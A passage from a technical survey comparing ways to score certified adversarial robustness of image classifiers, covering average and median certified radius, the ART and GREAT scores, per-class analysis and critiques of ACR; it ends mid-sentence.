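These gaps are small, but narrowing them further would take a lot of computation. Certification on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 already took about three days on part of a data-centre graphics card.

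The teachers are more accurate than the students under AutoAttack, at 72.41%, 41.99% and 33.16% in the same three settings. Melis and colleagues list the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images in each setting within the time limit. If those ten were a random sample, the certifiable share could still be as high as about 26%. Either way, there is almost no lower bound on the teachers' true robust accuracy.

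A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST, an earlier method that also learns from a teacher, under the same conditions as AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST has higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 59.80% and 69.97%, which includes AD-CERT's entire range, so either network could be more robust. AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy may also be partly due to tuning, since CC-DIST's own developer reported a certified accuracy of 64.60%.

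### Certified networks beside the attack leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives figures for the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks, the newest from 2024. To show how far certified networks are from those that do best under attack, the table compares the leaderboard's top network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with AD-CERT and its teacher. It also includes SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network that had the highest certified accuracy at this radius in Melis and colleagues' comparison.

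| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.6% | 75.28% | no figure |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% (ten images) |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | no figure | 40.39% |

The leader's 75.28% and AD-CERT's 35.84% come from different networks, so the 39-point difference between them is not a share of undecided images. The four accuracies have a fixed order only within one network.

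Two networks can still be ranked if the ranges for their true robust accuracy don't overlap. SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack, so SortNet is more robust on this test set at this radius, and no better attack or verifier could reverse that. The leader has no certified figure, but it is still very probably the most robust of the four. Its true robust accuracy could be below SortNet's certified 40.39% only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 35% of the test images. Stronger attacks have usually lowered the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks by much less than that. For example, the accuracy of the best-known early one fell from 47.04% to 44.04% in Croce and Hein's tests.

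Better verifiers would not bring AD-CERT level with the leader, because AD-CERT labels only 53.69% of the clean images correctly and its certified accuracy can't exceed that. Comparing both networks with the teacher suggests where the gap comes from. Under AutoAttack, the teacher is 5 points ahead of AD-CERT but 33 points behind the leader. Most of the gap is therefore between two networks that both lack certificates, and must come from differences such as network size, training data and training method. On clean images, the teacher is about 20 points ahead of AD-CERT and 20 behind the leader, so the loss of accuracy from making the network certifiable is much more visible there.

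Robustness to attack also lowers clean accuracy, though less than certified robustness does. Bunzel puts the top network in this category of the leaderboard 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The average network in the category is 12.0 points below that classifier and 7.6 points below an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

In the ℓ2 norm at radius 0.5, the leader has 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 from the previous section had 86.6% clean accuracy and 57.0% certified accuracy. The leader's accuracy under attack is again higher than the certified classifier's clean accuracy.

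On ImageNet, the leaderboard measures accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, where the top model reaches 62.12%, but certified radii are usually given in ℓ2. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 certificate would need that radius to cover the same attacks, and the largest radius usually reported is 3.

### Bounds for a single input

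Attacks and certificates can also bound the robust radius of a single input. A successful attack of size 1.1 proves that the radius is at most 1.1, and a certified radius of 0.64 proves that it is at least 0.64. Attacks such as FAB are useful for the upper bound because they search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a smaller perturbation gives a tighter bound.

A complete verifier can narrow the range by repeated halving. It first tests the midpoint, 0.87. If it proves robustness at that radius, the lower bound rises to 0.87, and if it finds a counterexample, the upper bound falls to 0.87 or less. Five such tests reduce the width of the range from 0.46 to about 0.014. Brau and colleagues also describe signed distance classifiers, which don't need this search. These networks are trained to output a score equal to the distance to the decision boundary, so the certified radius equals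 the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

These bounds add information about classifiers A and B from the ten-point example, which tie at a certified accuracy of 40% at r = 0.5. Each has four correct predictions without a certificate at that radius. Suppose the smallest successful attacks on those four points are:

| | Certified radii | Smallest successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 |
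| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 |

Attacks limited to a radius of 0.5 break one of A's points and all four of B's, so A's empirical robust accuracy is 70% and B's is 40%. B's true robust accuracy is exactly 40%, because its certified and empirical accuracies are both 40%, while A's is between 40% and 70%. A is therefore at least as robust as B at this radius. We could not tell this from the certified scores alone.

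### Attacking a smoothed classifier

An attack on a smoothed classifier has to change the majority vote, and an image that fools the base classifier may not do so. The base classifier's accuracy under attack can therefore fall below the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy without contradicting the certificate, which covers only the smoothed classifier.

The vote is also harder to attack. Brau and colleagues note that the smoothed classifier has no explicit formula and is accessible only by sampling. The gradient from a single noisy copy is itself noisy, and following it may not help the attack. Croce and Hein had the same problem with defences whose output varies randomly from run to run. They average 20 gradients before each PGD step, and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 evaluations. They leave out FAB because it stops at or very near the decision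 boundary, where a little randomness can undo the attack. In all nine of their tests of such defences, accuracy was lower than published, in one case 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

An evaluator who draws too few noisy copies of an attacked image can mistake a failed attack for a successful one. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64, so a perturbation of size 0.6 cannot change the smoothed classifier's prediction, but it can reduce the winning class's share of the vote to about 53% at worst. With only 100 copies, the class would then receive fewer than half of the votes about 23% of the time, and the attack would seem to have worked. With 10,000 copies, this practically never happens.

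An abstention on an attacked image is also ambiguous, because the vote may simply have been too close for the number of copies drawn. Counting abstentions as successful attacks can push the measured accuracy below the certified accuracy even when every certificate is valid. For the two scores to bound true robust accuracy, an evaluator should recheck each apparently successful attack with many fresh copies and count it only if another class clearly wins.

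## How are certified radii and margins averaged into one score?

In 2020, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER, their method for training smoothed classifiers, with SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains them on adversarial examples. The certified accuracy curves crossed: on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER was more accurate at radius 0.5 (59% to 57%), but SmoothAdv was more accurate at radius 0.75 (47% to 43%). Zhai and colleagues argued that such curves are hard to rank unless one classifier is better at every radius, so they added a score that doesn't require choosing a radius.

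### Average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero:

ACR = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

Here Rᵢ is the certified radius of input i if the prediction is correct, and zero if the classifier is wrong or abstains. In the ten-point example, the radii of A's eight correct predictions add up to 3.8, so its ACR is 0.38. B's add up to 7.2, so its ACR is 0.72. In the comparison above, MACER has an ACR of 0.556 and SmoothAdv 0.538.

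MACER's small lead is not surprising, because its training objective resembles the score. The objective adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for every correctly classified training image whose certified radius is below a target. In these experiments the target was 4σ, or 1.0 for σ = 0.25. Vote counts provide no useful gradient for training, so MACER averages the base classifier's class probabilities over the noisy copies and computes the radius from those averages.

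### The area under the curve

ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. An input with radius Rᵢ counts toward certified accuracy at every r up to Rᵢ and at none beyond it. It therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and length Rᵢ to the area, and the strips together have an area of (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n. In symbols, with CA(r) for certified accuracy and 1[Rᵢ ≥ r] equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

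∫ CA(r) dr = ∫ (1/n) Σ 1[Rᵢ ≥ r] dr = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ = ACR,

where the integrals run from zero to infinity.

A's curve is at 80% up to radius 0.3, then 60% up to 0.4, 40% up to 0.5, 30% up to 0.6 and 10% up to 0.7. The area under it is 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.38.

If one classifier's curve is above another's at every radius, its ACR must be higher. But a higher ACR doesn't imply a higher curve at every radius, because a lead at some radii can outweigh a deficit at others. Between radius 0 and 0.5, the area under A's curve is 0.34 and the area under B's is 0.32, so B's higher ACR comes entirely from radii above 0.5. One objection to ACR, discussed in the next section, is that it gives those radii too much weight.

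### Why errors count as zero

ACR also equals the share of correct predictions times the mean radius of those predictions, which is 0.8 × 0.475 for A and 0.8 × 0.9 for B. Leaving out the first factor would reward a classifier for failing on difficult inputs. If A misclassified the two points where its radius is 0.3, the mean radius of its correct predictions would rise from 0.475 to 0.53, but its ACR would fall from 0.38 to 0.32.

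*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) measured both averages on CIFAR-10 for a range of noise levels. The table's last column is the ACR divided by the mean radius of the correct predictions.

| σ | Mean radius, correct predictions only | ACR | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | about 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | about 64% |
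| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | about 47% |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.44 | about 35% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | about 18% |

The mean radius over correct predictions keeps rising with σ, even when the classifier gets most images wrong. ACR peaks near σ = 0.5 and then falls. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) conclude from this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* that ACR captures the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. ACR responds to both, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. The classifiers with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.50 have almost the same ACR, although the first is right about twice as often.

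### The median certified radius

The median certified radius is the middle value when the test set's radii are sorted, again with errors and abstentions counted as zero. It is the radius at which the certified accuracy curve falls below 50%. If a classifier gets fewer than half of the inputs right, its median is zero.

A's ten values in order are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so its median is 0.40. B has two values of 0, four of 0.3 and four of 1.5, so its median is 0.30. B's ACR is almost twice A's, but A has the better median.

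The ACR and the median rank A and B differently because B's four large radii contribute 0.60 of its ACR of 0.72, while the median does not reflect how large they are. If those radii were 15 instead of 1.5, B's ACR would be 6.12 and its median would still be 0.30. The median also does not reflect how small the smallest radii are. If A's two radii of 0.3 fell to zero, its median would stay at 0.40. A designer who cares only about the median can therefore neglect almost half of the test set.

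The same disagreement occurs among real classifiers. The certified accuracies that Zhai and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 are 0.25 apart in radius, which is enough to bracket each median:

| Training method | σ | Accuracy at r = 0 | ACR | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 74% | 0.538 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 50% | 0.709 | below 0.25 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 45% | 0.787 | 0 |
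| MACER | 0.25 | 81% | 0.556 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| MACER | 0.50 | 66% | 0.726 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| MACER | 1.00 | 45% | 0.792 | 0 |

The classifier with the highest average certified radius (ACR) has a median certified radius of zero because it mislabels or abstains on more than half of the images. The classifier with the highest ACR on ImageNet (1.008) also has a median of zero.

### Capping the radius and adding accuracy

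Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, wanted a score for choosing among networks that balance accuracy and robustness differently. They first cap each certified radius at a limit ε_max, so that larger certificates earn no extra credit. They then divide the average by ε_max, which gives a normalised ACR between 0 and 1, and combine it with clean accuracy (Acc) in an accuracy-robustness tradeoff score:

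ART = √(Acc × normalised ACR).

Nurlanov and colleagues chose this geometric mean because multiplying all radii by a constant doesn't change the ranking. With an ordinary average, it can. Suppose two networks have accuracies of 90% and 60% and normalised ACRs of 20% and 54%. Their ordinary averages are 55% and 57%, so the second network leads. Doubling the limit used to normalise the radii halves both ACRs. The averages become 50% and 43.5%, and the first network leads. ART is higher for the second network in both cases.

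But raising the limit can still change the ranking if some radii were above the old one. For classifiers A and B, with ACR again meaning the normalised version:

| ε_max | ACR, A | ACR, B | ART, A | ART, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A has the better score with the lower limit and B with the higher one. The normalised ACR is the average height of the certified accuracy curve between 0 and ε_max, so the evaluator still has to choose a radius, but this choice matters less than it does for certified accuracy at a single point.

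ART also counts accuracy twice, because ACR already includes it. If m is the mean normalised radius of the correct predictions, the normalised ACR is Acc × m, and ART is Acc × √m. Raising accuracy by 10% therefore raises ART by 10% if m stays the same, while raising m by 10% raises ART by only about 5%.

Nurlanov and colleagues introduced the score together with a training method called ACERT. Other methods based on interval bound propagation train on every image at the same perturbation size, which can be too demanding for images near a decision boundary. For each image, ACERT finds the largest size, up to ε_max, at which it can currently certify the image, then trains on the image at that size. This makes a training step about 3.3 times slower than with FastIBP, the main method they compared it with.

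Their CIFAR-10 results use the ℓ∞ norm with ε_max = 8.8/255. The "tuned" rows use the weight on clean images that gave the highest ART. SABR is another certified training method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Normalised ACR | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.84% | 0.0002% | 0.14% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 42.45% | 47.14% |
| FastIBP | 48.94% | 41.23% | 44.91% |
| FastIBP, tuned | 62.84% | 40.70% | 50.49% |
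| ACERT, tuned | 64.63% | 41.20% | 51.58% |

As intended, ART gives almost no credit to the accurate but uncertifiable network and ranks SABR below ACERT despite SABR's higher ACR. ACERT leads a tuned FastIBP by only about one point, and by 1.7 points on TinyImageNet. The paper's claim of up to twice the robustness applies to networks that keep more of their clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT has a normalised ACR of 18%, compared with 9% for FastIBP. Nurlanov and colleagues computed all the radii with interval bounds, so a stronger verifier could raise some methods' scores more than others'.

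### GREAT Score: averaging margins over generated images

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, average margins instead of radii, and use artificial images in place of a test set. A generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, produces an image of a chosen class. The classifier's scores for the image pass through a function, sigmoid or softmax, that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. The image then receives a score of

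√(π/2) · max(true-class margin, 0).

If the true class scores 0.8 and the next-highest class scores 0.3, the margin is 0.5, and multiplying it by the constant, about 1.25, gives the image a score of about 0.63. GREAT Score is the mean of these scores over the generated images, usually 500.

This requires one evaluation per image and no access to the network's internals. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues tested, it was hundreds of times faster than AutoAttack, and about 1,800 times faster for the largest networks. They also scored six face-analysis services that return only probabilities. All six did worse on generated faces with glasses than on faces without, and one scored 0.55 with glasses and 0.97 without.

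### What does a guarantee over generated images cover?

Li and colleagues present each image's score as a certified ℓ2 radius, and the mean, GREAT Score, as a lower bound on the classifier's average robust radius. Even if the proof is correct, the bound covers only images from the generator, which seem to be easier than real ones. All 17 CIFAR-10 networks in the study were more accurate under AutoAttack on generated images than on the real test set, by 5 to 14 percentage points. When computed on 500 real images instead, GREAT Score was lower for 15 of the networks and unchanged for two.

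The proof also has a gap in how it converts margins into radii. The conversion requires a limit on how fast the margin can change as the image changes, as with Lipschitz networks. Li and colleagues take their limit from a theorem about functions with values between 0 and 1. The average of such a function over standard Gaussian noise changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.8, per unit of shift in the noise. Dividing the margin by this limit gives the factor √(π/2). But the noise here is the generator's random input, whereas an attacker changes the finished image, so the theorem doesn't limit how fast the margin changes with the image.

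The claimed radius can be false. Multiplying the class scores of a softmax network by a very large constant doesn't change its robust radii, but it gives nearly every correct prediction a margin close to 1 and a score close to 1.25. If an input has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1, a certified radius of 1.25 for that input is wrong.

The published scores show the same dependence on scale. Li and colleagues calibrate GREAT Score by adjusting a temperature, a number that divides the scores inside the squeezing function. They looked for the temperature that best matched the ranking from an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Calibration raised one network's GREAT Score from 0.507 to 1.216 without moving its decision boundary. All 17 average scores remained below the average perturbation the attack found, which is consistent with a lower bound. However, Li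 and colleagues left out networks with zero accuracy under AutoAttack, where a violation of the bound would be most likely.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mean of a finite sample can be from the generator's true mean, but for 500 images and 95% confidence this limit is about 0.80, which is larger than any uncalibrated CIFAR-10 score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded quantities, gives a limit of about 0.08. That is precise enough to separate the strongest networks from the weakest, but not networks ranked next to each other.

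GREAT Score is therefore better seen as a fast statistic about margins than as a certificate. Its ranking of the 17 networks correlates with the attack leaderboard's at 0.66, or 0.90 after calibration, where 1 means identical order. The correlation depends heavily on the squeezing function. Li and colleagues tried four, which gave calibrated correlations of 0.90, 0.71, −0.25 and −0.50, and adopted the one with the highest.

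### Splitting the score by class

An average over all images can also hide classes on which a network does badly. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compute GREAT Score separately for each class. If Ω_k is the mean score of the n_k images in class k, and N is the total number of images, the overall score is

Ω = Σ (n_k / N) · Ω_k.

They applied this to 22 networks from the leaderboard, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, and summarised the differences between classes in four ways. The first two are the lowest class score and the gap between the highest and lowest. The third is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics, which is the average difference between two classes' scores divided by twice the mean score. The fourth subtracts half the gap from the mean score, so that networks with uneven class scores rank lower.

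"Cat" was the weakest class for 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and "dog" for the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest for ten. Three of the networks, under their leaderboard names, illustrate the range:

| Network | Overall | Automobile | Cat | Dog | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.652 | 0.218 | 0.336 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.232 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
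| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

Augustin2020 ranks second by overall score, but the penalty for its gap moves it to fifth. On ImageNet, two networks with overall scores of 0.36 and 0.28 each had at least one class with a score of 0.000.

The flaw in GREAT Score's proof also affects these class scores, so they don't certify anything about cats. But other evidence also suggests that classifiers are weak on cats. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the accuracy of smoothed classifiers and found 67% on cats and 92% on automobiles at σ = 0.12. At σ = 1.00, accuracy was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. ACR rose from 0.28 to 0.50 between these two noise levels, even though accuracy on cats fell by 45 percentage points.

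Shah and colleagues also report that the gap between classes tends to grow with the overall score, and conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally. This is partly arithmetic, since a network whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large gap. The Gini coefficient, which adjusts for the mean, suggests the opposite. It is between 0.10 and 0.15 for the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest overall scores, and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the eight with the lowest.

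### Errors earn nothing and cost nothing more

All of these scores give a wrong prediction zero, however stable or confident it is. Cutting the radii of B's two errors from 1.8 to 0.1 would leave its ACR, median and ART unchanged, as well as its certified accuracy. GREAT Score gives a misclassified image zero whether the wrong class leads by 0.98 or by 0.02. MACER's radius penalty skips misclassified training images, so it does nothing to make errors less stable. Only a score that gives errors negative credit, such as those described later, would distinguish B from a classifier with the same correct predictions but less stable errors.

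## Why can a higher average certified radius mislead?

A smoothed classifier can raise its average certified radius (ACR) by certifying inputs that had no certificate, or by enlarging certificates that were already large. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that ACR gives far too much weight to the second kind of improvement. They recommend no longer using it to evaluate smoothed classifiers. Three of the four researchers later developed the dual smoothing method described earlier.

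### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

Their theorem concerns a classifier that ignores its input and always answers with the most common class. Noise can't change the answer, so all N noisy copies vote the same way, and every certified radius is the largest that N copies allow, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). With K equally common classes, the classifier is right on one input in K, so

ACR = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) / K.

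As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the ACR grows without limit. To exceed a target M, an evaluator needs

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ)

noisy copies per input. (The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down.)

The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. With two classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, exceeding an ACR of 1 requires 301 copies, exceeding 2 requires about 218,000, and exceeding 3 requires about seven billion. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so with the usual 100,000 copies the constant classifier's ACR is only 0.38 at σ = 1.0, compared with 0.534 for a classifier trained on noisy images.

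Raising σ increases the constant classifier's ACR much faster, because the two are proportional. At σ = 2.5 the ACR is 0.95, higher than that of any CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper. Ordinary classifiers can't keep raising their ACR this way, because no class covers the whole input space as the constant classifier's single class does. Mohapatra and colleagues show that when a class occupies a narrow region, the certified radius of an input there first grows with σ and then falls to zero, because the noise moves most noisy copies of the input out of the region.

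The constant classifier's certificates are valid, since its predictions are stable. But in ACR, unlimited stability on a tenth of the inputs makes up for errors on the other nine tenths. Capping the radii, as the ART score does, prevents this. With any cap, the constant classifier's normalised ACR on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%.

The constant classifier also scores 10% on certified accuracy at every radius it can certify. This is poor at small radii but competitive at large ones. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2.5, a classifier trained on noisy images has a certified accuracy of only 2.3%.

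### Rankings that change with the number of samples

ACR also depends on the certification budget N, and the effect differs between classifiers. Sun and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a constant classifier with one that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9, for two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies (N) | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier: radius where it is right | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
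| Constant classifier: ACR | 0.565 | 0.750 | 0.913 |
| p_A = 0.9 everywhere: lower bound on p_A | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| p_A = 0.9 everywhere: ACR | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.909 |

The lead in ACR changes twice as the number of copies increases. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because its radius keeps growing, while the other classifier's radius levels off at 1.28. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has an ACR of about 1.9 and the other has about 1.3. But against an attacker limited to a radius of 1.0, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50%, compared with 100% for the other.

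Budgets vary in practice because sampling takes a lot of compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The evaluations described so far used between 200 and 100,000 copies.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive an approximate rule for the loss. If nearly all inputs have a p_A above 0.7, then

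ACR with N copies ≈ (1 − 1.64 · z/√N) × ACR with unlimited copies,

where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The rule predicts that 100 copies give 46% of the full ACR, 1,000 give 83% and 10,000 give 95%. They tested it on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with a second model sorting its answers into harmful and harmless. As predicted, 100 copies gave about half the ACR of 10,000 copies. Certified accuracy, averaged over radii, fell by only about 15%.

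The rule is only an approximation. Classifiers that rely on nearly unanimous votes lose a larger share of their ACR when the budget is cut, so a change of budget can change the rankings. In the two-class example, the classifier with p_A = 0.9 keeps about 60% of its ACR when N is cut from 100,000 to 100, while the constant classifier keeps 39%.

The median certified radius can have the same problem. On one of Li's network traffic datasets, the medians at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826, which are exactly the largest radii that 200 copies can certify. The vote must therefore have been unanimous for at least half of the inputs. These medians reflect the number of copies, N, and a larger N would probably raise them.

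### Why easy inputs dominate the average

Even with a fixed budget, equal improvements in p_A change ACR by very different amounts. Here p_A refers to the true class, so a misclassified input has a low p_A. Sun and colleagues call an input easy if its p_A is above 0.5 and hard if it is below.

The certified radius R satisfies Φ(R/σ) = p_A. Differentiating both sides with respect to p_A gives φ(R/σ) · (1/σ) · dR/dp_A = 1, where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. Therefore

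dR/dp_A = σ / φ(R/σ) = σ · √(2π) · exp(R²/2σ²).

The bell curve is very low far from its centre, and dividing by its height gives a very large slope. For σ = 1:

| p_A | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0 | 0.71 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| Slope dR/dp_A | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 38 | 297 | 2,526 |

A tiny increase in p_A adds about 1,000 times as much radius at 0.9999 as at 0.5. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. An input gains the same amount when its p_A rises from 0 to 0.76, but that change affects 76 noisy copies in 100 rather than fewer than one. Raising p_A from 0.10 to 0.45 does not increase the radius, because the slope is zero below 0.5.

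A defender of ACR could reply that attackers are limited by distance, not by p_A. An extra 0.7 of certified radius is the same distance whether gaining it took 1 vote in 100 or 76 votes in 100. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 isn't necessarily easier than raising it on a hard input.

The objection is therefore strongest when the extra distance has no practical use. Against an attacker limited to a radius of 0.5, increasing an input's radius from 0 to 0.7 makes the input safe and increasing it from 2.3 to 3.0 adds no protection, yet both changes raise ACR by the same amount.

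### Has ACR influenced training methods?

How much harm ACR does depends on whether researchers rely on it or merely report it alongside other scores. To find out, Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed a new best result, and eight of those ten reported ACR. Seven of the eight, including MACER from the previous section, made the claim without achieving higher certified accuracy at every radius.

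Sun and colleagues then compared the leading methods with Gaussian training, the simplest approach, which trains the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods give more inputs a p_A close to 1, but also give more inputs a p_A close to 0.

They also measured gradient norms, which indicate how strongly an image changes the network's parameters during training. These are the averages at σ = 0.5:

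| Training method | Hard inputs | Easy inputs | Easy ÷ hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 22.67 | 10.10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.62 | 5.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 19.32 | 14.99 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.79 | 11.72 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 7.12 | 30.45 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Hard inputs dominate Gaussian training, as expected, because the network has already learned the easy ones. All four newer methods shift weight towards easy inputs, and CAT-RS, which has the highest ACR, shifts it furthest. However, Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv despite putting relatively less weight on easy inputs. We also can't conclude from five methods that researchers chose these weights because of ACR, since anyone aiming for high certified accuracy at large radii would have a similar reason to focus on easy inputs.

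### A training recipe that targets ACR

If focusing on easy inputs is enough to raise ACR, a method designed to do only that should match the leaders. Sun and colleagues built one by making three changes to Gaussian training:

- **Discarding hard images.** Partway through training, they remove every training image whose p_A is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. On CIFAR-10 this leaves 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.
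- **Reweighting.** Every ten passes through the data, they estimate each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies. Images with larger radii then appear more often in training.
- **Adversarial noise.** Random noise rarely fools the network on an easy image, so there is little left to learn from it. They use PGD to change the direction of the noise, but not its length, until the network makes a mistake or the attack runs out of steps.

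The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for the full recipe, some of its parts and two existing methods.

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Discarding only | 0.627 | 68.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 7.0% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 9.3% |
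| Adversarial noise only | 0.701 | 63.4% | 56.2% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| Full recipe | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |

The full recipe has a 35% higher ACR than Gaussian training, but its clean accuracy is 9.4 percentage points lower. Someone choosing by ACR alone would not see that loss. The recipe's lead over CAT-RS is too small to matter here, since three repeated runs gave an average ACR of 0.759. The lead is clear only at σ = 1.0, where the recipe scores 0.844 and CAT-RS 0.815.

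On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues leave out the reweighting step to save time. The recipe still achieves 94.6% of the best existing method's improvement in ACR over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 96.5% at σ = 0.5 and 85.2% at σ = 1.0.

The effects of the separate steps only partly support the claim that ACR rises at the expense of hard inputs. At σ = 0.5, discarding a fifth of the training images barely changes clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at every larger radius in the table. The network would probably have misclassified most of those images anyway. The large drop in clean accuracy occurs when adversarial noise is added, which pushes votes on easy images towards unanimity. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding 42% of the training images lowers clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

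The recipe also does more than ignore hard images. At σ = 0.5, adversarial noise alone raises ACR more than either of the other steps alone, and related techniques are already part of SmoothAdv and CAT-RS. The experiment shows that a method can reach a record ACR without trying to be robust on all inputs, but it doesn't establish that existing methods get their scores by neglecting hard ones.

Sun and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could have a high ACR while consistently failing on some difficult faces, and they add in a summary for general readers that this could lead to unfairness. Their overall accuracies don't show which kinds of image are classified less accurately, so this is a plausible risk rather than a finding. The earlier figures for smoothed classifiers on cats, where accuracy collapsed while ACR rose, make it more plausible.

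### Gains at large radii

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that methods developed with ACR have made progress at large radii. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 20.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 1.75, compared with 4.8% for Gaussian training. CAT-RS's lower clean accuracy may be worth accepting for a user who faces an attacker that strong.

Gains at large radii don't always lower accuracy at small ones. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS has the same clean accuracy as Gaussian training, 43.6%, and higher certified accuracy at every nonzero radius in the paper's results. At radius 3.5 it certifies 17.0% of images, compared with 9.0% for Gaussian training. Its higher ACR (1.071 against 0.875) reflects a better classifier by any of the scores discussed so far.

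The training recipe built to target ACR is still useful. In their later work on dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues use a network trained with it for large radii, where they describe its performance as state of the art.

### Best certified accuracy over all noise levels

Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements for ACR. The first, for methods that all use the same N and α, is to fix a radius and report the highest certified accuracy that each method achieves at any σ. This compares each method at its best, as researchers who use verifiers already do when they train a network for a chosen radius.

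Applying this rule to their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gives:

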